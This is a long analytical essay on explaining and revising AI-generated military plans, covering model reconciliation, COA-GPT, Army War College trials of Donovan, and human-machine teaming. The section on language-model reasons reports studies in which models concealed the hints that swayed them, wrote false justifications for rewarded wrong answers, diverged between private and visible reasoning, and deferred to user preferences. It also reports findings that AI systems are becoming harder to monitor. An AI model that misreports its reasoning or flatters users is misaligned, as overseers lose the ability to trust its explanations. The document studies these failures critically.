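Now suppose the north road crosses a canal bridge. The tool's database lists the bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes, but flood damage has reduced it to 30. Each loaded truck weighs 40 tonnes.

None of the answers about the routes would change. The gap would still be 0.8 and the tipping point 33.3, and the convoy would still stop at the canal. Such questions show what follows from the tool's description of the world, but not whether that description is true. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the solver share the same actions and objects and essentially the same starting facts. They concentrate on differences in constraints, preferences and the measure of cost. Their method is therefore well suited to finding the disputed weight but not the damaged bridge.

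*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) argues that users in safety-critical work will not accept an explanation from a planner or model other than the one they use and trust, so an explanation tool should use the same planner and model. This keeps the answers true to the original plan, but it also means that every answer relies on the 60-tonne figure.

Asking what the plan assumes works better. Fox and colleagues describe software that lists the fixed facts a plan's steps depend on and raises an alarm if one proves false. In their example, an underwater vehicle detected at time 215 that it could not pass between two points on its route. The plan did not need that passage until time 401, which left time to replan. A similar list for the convoy would include the bridge's load limit, and an engineer who had seen the damage would object immediately.

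But a large plan may rest on hundreds of such facts, and a tired staff will not read them all. The list also cannot include anything the problem description leaves out. An officer who already doubts the bridge can set its load limit to 30 tonnes and see the plan switch to the south road, but only if the description represents load limits. If it doesn't, the officer cannot ask about them, because the method only works when the user and the solver share a vocabulary.

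### When the officer and the tool disagree about the facts

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), by Chakraborti and colleagues, starts from disagreements about the facts. People judge a machine's plan by their own understanding of the problem, so a plan that is best under the machine's model may look foolish to them. The tool should therefore find a small set of corrections to a person's understanding that makes the plan look best to them too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as this kind of update to the person's mental model.

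Suppose the operations officer believes that enemy artillery still covers the north road and puts the probability of loss at 0.25. North then scores 9.0, and the recommendation looks reckless. The tool's data show that the artillery left yesterday. The officer needs only this one fact out of all those behind the plan, which makes the method attractive to a staff with little time.

To pick out that fact, the tool needs information about what the officer believes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the original method assumed the tool already had this information. The method also assumed a perfectly rational user. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that people are not perfectly rational but reports that studies have found the explanations useful in many situations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes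 experiments with map displays in which people understood the explanations and thought them necessary. Krarup and colleagues avoid guessing at the user's beliefs by letting the user's questions guide the process.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe explanation as correcting the human's mistaken idea of the machine's model. In a headquarters, however, the machine's model may itself be wrong. If the tool reports, from a faulty database, that the canal bridge can carry 60 tonnes, the engineer who inspected the bridge will notice the error. An officer who has not seen it will probably accept the figure and stop worrying about the north road. Who receives the explanation therefore matters as much as its content, and a staff would do well to send each assumption to the section that can check it.

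### Reasons written by a language model

When a solver answers a question by running the calculation again, the answer is faithful in the sense of premise 3, even if the data are wrong. A language model can answer the same question without calculating anything. It might write that the north road is faster and that the risk is manageable. Both statements could be true even if the model chose the north road because the commander had stated a preference for it in the guidance included in the prompt.

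Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in April 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one. DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In another experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

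Many newer models write long private reasoning before the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which misleading hints had swayed 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The private reasoning and the visible answer diverged for 55.4 per cent of these answers. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models, so an armed force choosing between models should measure it for each one. One type of hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, which is a danger in a headquarters where everyone knows what the commander prefers.

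An explanation that fails to mention a hint is not necessarily false. Exame also reports July 2026 work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures of faithfulness. But there is also evidence of unfaithful explanations that does not rely on planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which leading models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. Its own counterfactual experiments also turned up reasoning that left out important parts of a model's decision.

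The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from a test that resembles a planner's what-if. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, for example on whether a patient had heart disease, and for their reasons. Other models then predicted what each one would answer if a detail or two of the case changed, first without seeing its reasons and then with them. The measure of success was

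*gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If reasons raise accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, for instance, they remove 8 of the 30 points of error, which counts as a gain of about 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own reasons helped more than those a different, stronger model gave for the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to what drives their decisions.

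However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. An officer who had read the first answer would have predicted the second one wrongly.

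These were short judgements with two possible answers, and a campaign plan has many more parts that an explanation could misreport. Progress since then may have helped. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method that makes models' reasoning more useful for predicting their answers and more likely to mention hints. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

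*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect. Its own test inserts an error into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the model's continuation follows the error. If the conclusion stays the same no matter how the reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

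A staff can do something similar. If a model's output gives cover from woods as the reason for choosing the southern crossing, an officer can delete the woods from the input and ask again. One repeat is not enough, because a language model may give different answers to identical questions. If the southern crossing is the answer in 70 per cent of runs with or without the woods, one run with them and one without will differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the officer may wrongly conclude that the woods mattered. Comparing 20 runs with the woods and 20 without would be much more reliable, but it would use up time that the staff expected the tool to save.

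### What the Army War College found

Language models have also had trouble with the calculations themselves. In late May 2025, the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership used Donovan, a Scale AI product built on language models, in a week-long classified war game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when players asked for movement times, Donovan guessed an answer from its database instead of calculating one. It also could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables worse, and it could not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The tool did not improve afterwards because the programme that paid for the licences could not fund further development.

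*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the same weaknesses in calculation, geography and memory from experiments with theatre army staff, who plan for an entire region. It also recounts a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team used Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Asking what the plan assumed about supplies could have exposed the problem earlier.

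In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the AI tool Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about unprecedented situations. One omission by one model is far too little evidence for that claim, especially since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. The exercise does show that people and a tool can overlook the same subject, and questioning the tool doesn't help if nobody thinks to ask about that subject.

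Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, but practitioners were still reporting similar problems well after these games. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to develop courses of action for battalions. The adapted platform produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade gave each staff section its own chatbot for an April 2026 exercise but did not use the chatbots to develop courses of action. Bell told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

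### Joining a language model to a solver

The obvious remedy is to let the language model handle the conversation and have other software do the calculations. Barry and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, give the example of moving an infantry brigade from an airfield to its battle positions through difficult terrain. A talented planner needs several hours to work out the time, fuel and ammunition, and Barry and Wilcox expect a combined system to do it in seconds. The Army's staff college tried a simpler version in a war game in November 2025. Small Wars Journal reports that the college gave a language model tables of missile probabilities, along with a map grid to compensate for its weak spatial reasoning.

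Fouilhé and colleagues tested a fuller combination. Language models, all versions of GPT-4.1-mini, turned a user's question into a formal one, a solver computed the answer, and a language model put it into plain English. The 131 participants, none of them military, had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which conflicted in 224 ways. Half typed questions freely or picked from the tool's suggestions, and the rest chose questions from a fixed menu and got answers from templates.

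The people who could converse with the tool found it more helpful than the menu group did. They scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, against 20.5 for the menu group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Within the conversation group, those who asked more questions tended to score higher, although this may be because more capable or motivated people asked more. In an earlier pilot, people had often struggled to think of questions. When the tool offered suggestions, 62 per cent of the questions came from its list. Suggestions help a novice get started, but if a staff relies on them, the tool's list determines what the staff examines.

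This arrangement largely solves the arithmetic problem, because the language model no longer has to guess, but translation errors are still possible. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Some failures only led it to ask for an unnecessary clarification. More worryingly, in others it mistook a new question for a follow-up and answered without consulting the solver. Such an answer can look just like a calculated one, although users typically responded by asking for clarification. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the plain-English summaries matched the solver's results.

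Designers can reduce these risks by showing the officer the exact constraint the solver received ("convoy must use south road; all other inputs unchanged") and printing the solver's figures next to the summary. The tool should also label any answer that involved no calculation, because a language model can produce invented facts as easily as real ones.

Map tools and solvers still depend on their data. A planner who works out a brigade's move by hand may call an engineer about a bridge that seems doubtful. A combined system reads the same bridge records without anyone looking at them, so the staff would need to use some of the time it saves to check them.

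## Revising a plan together with the tool

An officer who learns why a plan sends the convoy north may want to revise the plan. A revision replaces the original plan and the staff continues from the new version, whereas a query leaves the original in force, even when the tool has to solve the problem again to answer it.

Staff could also learn from each change by seeing how it affects the rest of the plan. But officers can just as well revise a plan to fit what they already believed and learn nothing more about it. Engineers have built tools for revising plans since the 1990s, but they have mostly evaluated the plans and the time spent on them, and seldom what the planners understood.

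### Mixed-initiative planning

TRAINS-95, a program from the University of Rochester, helped a person route trains between cities in the eastern United States and Canada. Users could speak, type or click on a map. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, call this mixed-initiative planning: the person and the computer take part in the conversation on a roughly equal footing, and each does what it is good at. The person brings the goals, along with preferences that are hard to put into numbers, and the computer keeps track of the details. The work goes round in a loop:

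1. Focus on one goal, such as getting a train to Syracuse.
2. Gather constraints on how to reach it.
3. Produce a solution as soon as the program can do so efficiently.
4. Criticise the solution. The user either adds constraints, which leads back to step 2, or accepts it and turns to the next goal.

In one session the user asked for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program drew one that ran through Cincinnati and warned that construction was delaying traffic there, so the user chose to go via Charleston and Buffalo instead. Moments earlier the program had warned of a five-hour delay at Toledo, and the user had accepted the delay. The program had no information about how much the user cared about time, so it could only report the delay and leave the judgement to the user.

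TRAINS-95 produced a complete draft plan early, whereas many planning programs of the time put off firm choices for as long as they could. Ferguson and his colleagues thought people would work more efficiently with something to criticise, as committees do with a "straw man" proposal. When the user added a constraint, the program looked for a new route that changed the existing plan as little as possible. This makes revising much more informative, because the user can attribute any difference between the two versions to the new constraint.

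Ferguson and colleagues also analysed an hour of people solving such problems together. Suggesting courses of action made up 23 per cent of what they said, and evaluating and comparing options made up 25 per cent. Much of the rest was spent establishing the facts, clearing up misunderstandings and discussing how to tackle the problem. One hour is a small sample, but it suggests that a tool that only writes and rewrites plans would cover about a quarter of the conversation.

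Sixteen students tried TRAINS-95 after watching a two-minute training video and completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions. They had to step in because the researchers had deliberately weakened the route planner, which could handle only short stretches of track and chose among the possible paths at random. Users have less reason to step in when a planner usually gets the route right.

Revising a plan may be worthwhile even when the planner is excellent. TRIPS, the successor to TRAINS-95, helped users with problems such as evacuating an island before a hurricane. Ferguson and Allen (1999), in *TRIPS*, report that planning from scratch was not the system's most important function, because users cannot fully specify their goals in advance in any reasonably complex situation. Users discover constraints and add objectives as the plan takes shape. A commander might not realise that leaving the infantry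 without tanks for six hours is unacceptable until seeing a finished timetable for the river crossing.

### A whole plan first, changes afterwards

From the late 1990s on, the Army funded a very different design. The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) took a commander's sketch and short statement, containing between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, and expanded them into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions, with estimated routes, timings, losses and supplies. This took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The user could then alter the sketch or edit the detailed plan directly. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, explain that they played down the mixed-initiative style because it takes time and raises problems that researchers still understood poorly.

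They expected officers to treat CADET somewhat like a spreadsheet, changing a key entry and seeing the details recalculated within seconds. The comparison also suggests that an officer might learn more from changing an input than from typing over a result, because changing an input in a spreadsheet shows everything that depends on it.

To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott's team had nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, grade plans for five scenarios without knowing who or what had made them. The researchers disguised some machine-made plans with spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human ones 4.4, but the grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of one point. The saving in labour was much clearer, since a CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly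 all of it review and editing, whereas three or four officers typically spend two to eight hours on this work.

Users had trouble understanding CADET's plans, however. CADET presented them as a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre and logistics down the side. Officers use such tables all the time, but Kott and colleagues suggest that they work well as shorthand for one's own reasoning and much less well for conveying someone else's. An officer who writes "smoke, 0200" in a cell remembers the reasoning behind it, but one who reads the same words in a machine's table has no such memory, and being able to edit the cell doesn't provide the reasoning.

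### How COA-GPT works

TRAINS-95 interpreted its users' sentences with 275 grammar rules and a dictionary of 1,700 words. A language model makes that machinery unnecessary, and officers can ask for changes in whatever words they like. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a tool that they built at the Army Research Laboratory on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one for text and one that could also read images. A planner works with it as follows:

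1. A standing prompt sets out the model's job. It lists two permitted commands, one for moving to a point while fighting anything on the way and one for attacking a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must receive one command. The prompt also contains some military doctrine.
2. The staff supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of all known units, each with an identification number, type and position. The image-reading version also takes a satellite picture with the forces marked on it.
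3. The model proposes several COAs. Each has a name, a short description and a map on which arrows show movements and attacks.
4. The commander picks one and asks for changes in plain language.
5. The model writes a new version, and the exchange continues until the commander approves it.
6. The software plays the approved plan through a simulator several times and reports a score and the losses on both sides.

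The doctrine given to the model in step 1 is only five sentences long and mostly names the forms of manoeuvre and the types of offensive and defensive task. It mentions envelopment, for example, but gives no guidance on when an envelopment fails. Anything more has to come from the model's general training or from the officer.

The order of the steps also limits what a commander can learn. The simulation runs after approval, so a commander who revises the plan twice sees the arrows move each time but not whether either change won more ground or led to more deaths. The software doesn't require this order, so a designer could run the simulator after every revision and show the results next to the map.

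### The TigerClaw test

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT on Operation TigerClaw, a scenario that Army researchers had built in the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armour, had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in software controlled 17 enemy units and never changed their plan in response to an attack. They defended the main crossings from fixed positions, while one aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

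For each variant of the tool, the researchers generated five COAs and ran each one ten times. Some variants received no feedback, while others received one or two messages, always with the same wording. The first was an instruction to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was an instruction to assign only the scout unit to the northern bridge and split the remaining non-aviation units into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units.

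Each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed added 10 points to the score, while each friendly unit lost or pulled back over a bridge subtracted 10. Even without feedback, the text version had a higher average score than all the earlier AI methods in the comparison, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. Feedback raised the average further and made the scores vary less. The best variant came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard.

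COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because each unit received a single order at the start and followed it to the end, while the expert and the other programs could adjust throughout. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The scoring partly hides the difference in losses, because a unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost still adds 10 points. Taking the objective itself earns no points. A commander who gave casualties more weight than this formula does would rank the plans differently.

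### Obedience and comprehension

In the two messages, a human gives every unit a task. The first assigns both aviation units, and the second gives the scout its bridge and sends the remaining 13 units towards the artillery. This leaves the model to choose little more than which unit joins which group. Plans that follow the same detailed instructions will resemble each other, so the drop in variation would be expected from any tool that follows instructions. The rise in the average partly reflects the quality of the instructions, which came from researchers who had already trained other software on this scenario.

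Fifty runs per variant are also weaker evidence than they appear, because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in scores to differences between the plans. Each average therefore rests on closer to five independent observations than fifty.

The test is good evidence that a language model can turn plain-language instructions into changed orders. Commanders need this, because a tool that ignored their instructions would be useless however clever its plans were. But the test doesn't show whether revising a plan helps an officer understand it, because the feedback came from a script and nobody measured comprehension. The test also never included a bad instruction, such as sending all 16 units over one defended bridge, so it doesn't show whether the model would object, as a competent operations officer would, or simply obey.

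COA-GPT produces what looks like a professional judgement of its own plans. Its template requires an overview explaining why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others, which are tests that staffs apply to COAs in the MDMP. The overview comes before the list of orders, and a language model writes from beginning to end, so it describes the plan as feasible before it has written what any unit will do. The prompt printed for the experiment also calls for only one COA, so there are no others to distinguish it from. A staff that treated the overview as a completed check would be relying on wording that the template requires.

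Both sample orders in the template contain errors. One tells a mechanized infantry unit to carry out "move_unit", a command missing from the permitted list. The other is meant for an aviation unit but carries the infantry unit's identification number, and it omits the target's coordinates, which the command requires. Software that followed the identification numbers literally would assign both orders to the infantry and none to the aircraft. The orders are examples for the model to imitate, and their errors do not show that the plans in the test contained the same mistakes. Goecks and Waytowich do not report how often the model's commands were invalid.

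An officer would have little chance of noticing such a fault. The map could show an arrow from the aircraft to its target, and the summary could describe air support, while the underlying order moved a different unit. Revising in plain language can't reliably fix this, because the officer would have to notice the fault first. A short conventional program could catch it every time by checking that each unit has exactly one order, that the command is on the list and that no coordinates are missing. The officer would then be free to consider whether air support is a good idea.

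### Trials in 2026

COA-GPT has since moved from the video game to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a very large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Amar Marathe, the programme manager, calls communicating intent to machines across a scattered team a major scientific hurdle. The new interface lets leaders at several levels of command draw on a shared map to direct the software.

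Drawing suits many instructions better than typing. A line along the edge of a wood is quicker to draw and more precise than a sentence describing it. But if a commander draws a route behind the woods to hide the brigade, the software receives only the route, not the reason for it. An interface that conveys the commander's intent would have to capture both.

The laboratory's announcement, published while the exercise was still running, contains no measurements of how soldiers performed or what they understood. It says that the team regularly runs experiments with soldiers and uses their feedback. Future work will examine how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need. Because the testbed is modular and researchers can easily swap its components, the 2024 scores, which come from one arrangement of GPT-4 and a game, may not apply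 to the version that went to Fort Irwin.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a newer Army prototype that lets leaders of small units, well below a brigade staff, see the consequences of a plan before they commit to it. The leader draws a route in a map application that soldiers already use, and a simulator plays out the movement over realistic terrain. A second mode is meant to use reinforcement learning to search for better plans. Corbett allows up to six hours for results, reasoning that planning at this level usually takes hours. That might be fast enough for producing one plan, but a leader who waited six hours for each version would not revise much. CADET took 20 seconds, which made a series of changes practical.

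The simulator also limits the lessons because it cannot represent reconnaissance, so a squad leader could not find out what sending two soldiers ahead to look at the village would change. Corbett has planned but not yet run a study of how much mental effort and time leaders need to use the tool.

Students at the Army's staff college have had more practice at revising. *More than a buzzword*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a one-day war game in which 32 students tested courses of action with an AI agent. They read the agent's account of each turn, about a page and a half long, and gave it clarifications. Each turn took about 20 minutes, and they completed nine, whereas players of a dice-driven game usually complete about two in a day. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build the agent, said the "aha" moment was refining the prompts over and over, because she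 realised that the AI needs guidance and should not be trusted blindly.

Her account partly supports the case for revising. She learned about the machine, one of the four things a planner needs to understand, partly by building it. DVIDS also says the exercise deepened understanding of doctrine but reports no test of this. Nine turns give students more chances to see a plan fail, although they could also spend those turns learning how to phrase questions for the agent.

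### Teaching the tool as well as changing the plan

In COA-GPT, feedback changes the plan but not the model. The Army Research Laboratory wants to go further with interactive machine learning, in which people guide and adapt an algorithm's behaviour by giving it instructions, demonstrating what they want, correcting its proposed actions, or rating and comparing results. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme covering planning algorithms, the make-up of human-AI teams, and ways of extending both to a wide range of battlefields. "Scalable" means that the methods should also work with many people, many AI agents, several levels of command and poor communications.

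A companion paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), describes a fictional user, Staff Sergeant Hill, who adjusts courses of action by talking to a plan generator, sketching, moving units in a virtual sandbox, or highlighting part of a plan and saying "good," "bad," or "fix that." In this scenario, the machine changes the plan immediately and gives feedback on risks and benefits.

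These instructions differ greatly in how much information they give the software. "Fix that" indicates only that something is wrong, so the software has to infer what. Another of the paper's examples, an instruction to approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen, gives both the change and the reason, which the sergeant has to know in order to state it. Software that uses the reason properly can look for other ways to stay hidden and warn the staff if the new direction is exposed.

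Feedback from several people may conflict. For example, an intelligence officer may rate the southern crossing "good" because the woods hide it, while a logistics officer rates it "bad" because of the track. Software that averages the two ratings would record the staff as indifferent and lose both reasons. Madison and colleagues report that most existing methods either learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. They list two open problems: handling conflicting feedback and passing on critical information that only a minority has. That minority may be a single person, such as the engineer who has seen the damaged bridge.

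A tool that learns from its users could also become more opaque to their successors. Madison's team hopes such systems will retain expertise when officers move to other posts. But if one commander spends a year teaching the software to avoid night crossings, the next may find that it never proposes them and have no record of why. A log of each piece of feedback, who gave it and why would help.

McDowell and colleagues raise a more basic concern about their own vision. They think many planning customs, such as repetition, group discussion and restating ideas in different forms, survive because they give commanders and staffs a shared understanding and mutual trust. Attempts to introduce advanced technology often replace these customs. The Modern War Institute reports that one brigade staff kept the discussion and had AI draft the order from a transcript. Sergeant Hill, by contrast, can reach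 a finished plan alone in a few minutes.

### What a change can teach

Revising a plan can lead to real understanding if officers test each change separately. Suppose the tool plans the southern crossing, and an officer asks it to send the tanks first and to add a smoke screen in the north as a distraction. The new version finishes two hours later. The officer might conclude that both changes cause a slight delay and accept them. Testing them separately would have shown that sending the tanks first adds three hours, because they tear up the track ahead of the bridging trucks, and that the smoke saves one. The officer would then know that the whole plan depends on the track and that the smoke is worth having.

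Trying one change at a time only works if the tool leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. TRAINS-95 was designed to change the plan as little as possible. A language model that rewrites the whole plan may also move a battalion that nobody mentioned, and may move it differently on the next attempt. The staff therefore needs a display that marks every difference between the versions, including those no one requested.

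Predicting the result of each change tests officers' understanding, and it would also teach them more as they revise. Officers who expect the tanks to add half an hour, and then see them add three hours, have found something they had not understood about the plan. Without the prediction, officers can easily look at the new timetable and feel they knew it all along.

The opposing argument is that people usually revise a plan because they dislike something in it, not to find things out, and they stop when they like the result. An officer who wrongly believes that enemy artillery still covers the north road will tell the tool to send the convoy south. The tool does so, and the officer never asks the question that might have corrected the mistake. Language models make this worse when they agree too readily with the user. The finished plan then looks like the joint view of an experienced officer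 and a powerful machine, although it reflects only the officer's view.

This argument is persuasive about tools that only carry out instructions, but less so about tools that also report the disadvantages of doing so. If the display showed that the southern route scored worse than the northern one, and listed the assumption about artillery that produced the difference, the officer would have a good reason to pause. Hill's imaginary software does this when it gives feedback on risks and benefits, provided that a simulator or solver calculates them. The 2024 version of COA-GPT did not, because the simulation ran only after the commander had approved the plan.

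An experiment could test how much officers learn from revising a plan with the tool. Each officer who revised a plan would be paired with one who studied the same final version for the same length of time without changing it. Both groups would then look for planted errors and adapt the plan with the tool switched off. Better results among the officers who revised would be evidence that they had learned from doing so, while equal results would mean that revising had given them control of the plan but no extra understanding. Each officer would need to be tested on more than one error, because chance alone can produce a sizeable difference on a single error. If half of all officers find a given error whichever group they are in, the number who find it will still differ by four or more between two groups of 16 about one time in five.

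## Learning a machine's habits through long practice

An officer learns about one plan at a time by querying and revising. A staff that works with the same tool for months might also learn its habits, such as overestimating how fast trucks move on poor tracks, just as the staff learns which colleague is too optimistic about fuel. Planners could then use an opaque tool responsibly even if its explanations were unfaithful, because they would be relying on their own experience with it. Most of the five premises concern questions and answers, so this way of reaching adequate understanding does not depend on them.

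### Using, supervising and teaming

In human-machine teaming, people and a machine depend on each other's contributions and adjust to each other. An officer who enters distances into a fuel calculator is only using it, because the calculator does the same sum whatever the officer is trying to achieve. Supervising a machine takes more work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes supervisory control as people allocating tasks to machines and then monitoring their performance. An officer who has a tool schedule the bridge crossing and checks the timetable afterwards is supervising it. The work becomes teaming if the tool warns that the timetable has no slack, the officer replies that the track is worse than the map shows, and both change their part of the plan as a result.

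Military writers often use the term more loosely. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, define it as using AI and autonomous systems alongside human decision-makers, analysts and operators. They urge the Pentagon to apply teaming to decision-support software as well as to drones. By that definition, anyone who uses ChatGPT Mil is already in a team. Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain*, goes further and includes a Marine with a rifle. These definitions are so broad that a team can meet them without working well.

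### What a machine needs to be a team player

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* that users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew up a longer list of requirements, based on what people need when they work together. The headings below follow theirs, and the examples come from the river crossing.

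1. Basic Compact. This is an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to give notice before dropping out. A tool that has lost its map data should announce it.
2. Adequate models. The machine keeps track of what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Predictability. The engineers can guess roughly what the tool will do if the river rises.
4. Directability. People can change the machine's behaviour, for instance by ruling out daylight crossings in advance.
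5. Revealing status and intentions. The tool shows that it is still comparing routes and has not settled on one.
6. Interpreting signals. It registers that the commander has turned down three northern routes in a row.
7. Goal negotiation. It can take part when the staff has to choose between the southern site and finishing by dawn.
8. Collaboration. It treats every plan as provisional and open to change by others.
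9. Managing attention. It points out the one changed assumption that matters among 50 that don't.
10. Controlling costs. Messages and checks take no more time than they are worth.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the ninth challenge with aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. When the automation nears its limit, the pilots have to take over late and unprepared. A planning tool could similarly use up a timetable's slack by finding another route each time a road closes. The plan would look workable until one more closure made it impossible.

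In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make with each other. Language models have made parts of the list easier, since a planner can now discuss conflicting goals with a tool in plain English. But tools still have trouble warning planners when they fail. When the AI tool Donovan guessed movement times in the Army War College's game, the guesses looked like any other answer.

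The third challenge conflicts with many designers' wish for tools that adapt to their users. A tool that adapts becomes harder for its users to predict, and Klein and colleagues warn that people may then be reluctant to adapt to it. A staff could learn a machine's habits more easily if those habits didn't change.

### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into an engineering method, which they developed for robots and called coactive design. It starts from interdependence, meaning the relationships that parties rely on to manage what they need from each other. Some needs are "hard", as when a staff cannot compare thousands of timetables before dawn without a computer. Others are "soft": either party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. From these relationships the designer works out three requirements, each of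 which applies in both directions:

- Observability means that each party can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. The staff can see that the tool's road data are four days old, and the tool receives the engineers' latest report.
- Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning its own actions.
- Directability means that each party can influence the other through orders, suggestions or warnings.

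The design should provide enough of each, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. To judge how much is enough, the designer lists every task, who could perform or support it, and how reliably each could do so. For the crossing timetable, the list might record that the tool can do the sums but is unreliable about the track, and that an engineer could correct its errors. The interface then needs a place for the engineer's report and a mark on every figure that depends on it.

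A solution can create a new dependency. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Likewise, a staff that uses a tool to plan its timetables needs someone to keep the tool's road data up to date, a job that did not exist when the logistics officer telephoned the engineers.

SRI, an American research institute, is applying the approach to courses of action. Its researchers use AI to divide a mission into interdependent tasks and match people and machines to them. According to SRI's *Designing Better Human-Machine Teams*, approaches that rely on language models alone tend to do poorly on observability and directability. SRI therefore constrains the models with a "doctrine" shared by every person and program in the team, which also makes the team more predictable. SRI has run a study with its own staff as users, but this account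 does not give the results.

### Teammate or tool

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute over the word "teammate" to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined people and computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined computers as extensions of their users. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the most vocal modern critic of "teammate" and prefers "supertool".

Shneiderman objects partly because the word misdescribes software. A human teammate makes commitments, shares the danger and can be ashamed of a bad plan, while a planning tool does none of this. Designers who take the metaphor seriously may work on making the tool seem human when users need better controls. He also objects that the word blurs responsibility. If "the team" made a plan that fails, each person can shift some of the blame to the software, which nobody can punish. The player who defended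 Donovan's unworkable plan by saying the machine had approved it was doing something similar.

One reply, in the online discussion *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), is that a machine can be a teammate in the way an animal can. This comparison doesn't imply that the machine is in control or humanlike. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick" instead.

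Shneiderman's first point is right about full human teamwork, and Klein and colleagues concede this when they compare future machine teammates to a young child or a novice. It doesn't undermine the definition of teaming used here, which covers only how people arrange the work and assigns the machine no duties. His second point, about blame, applies whatever the machine is called, since a staff can blame a supertool too. A headquarters can address this by naming, before the tool produces anything, the officer responsible for each part of the plan.

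### Wood's case for familiarity

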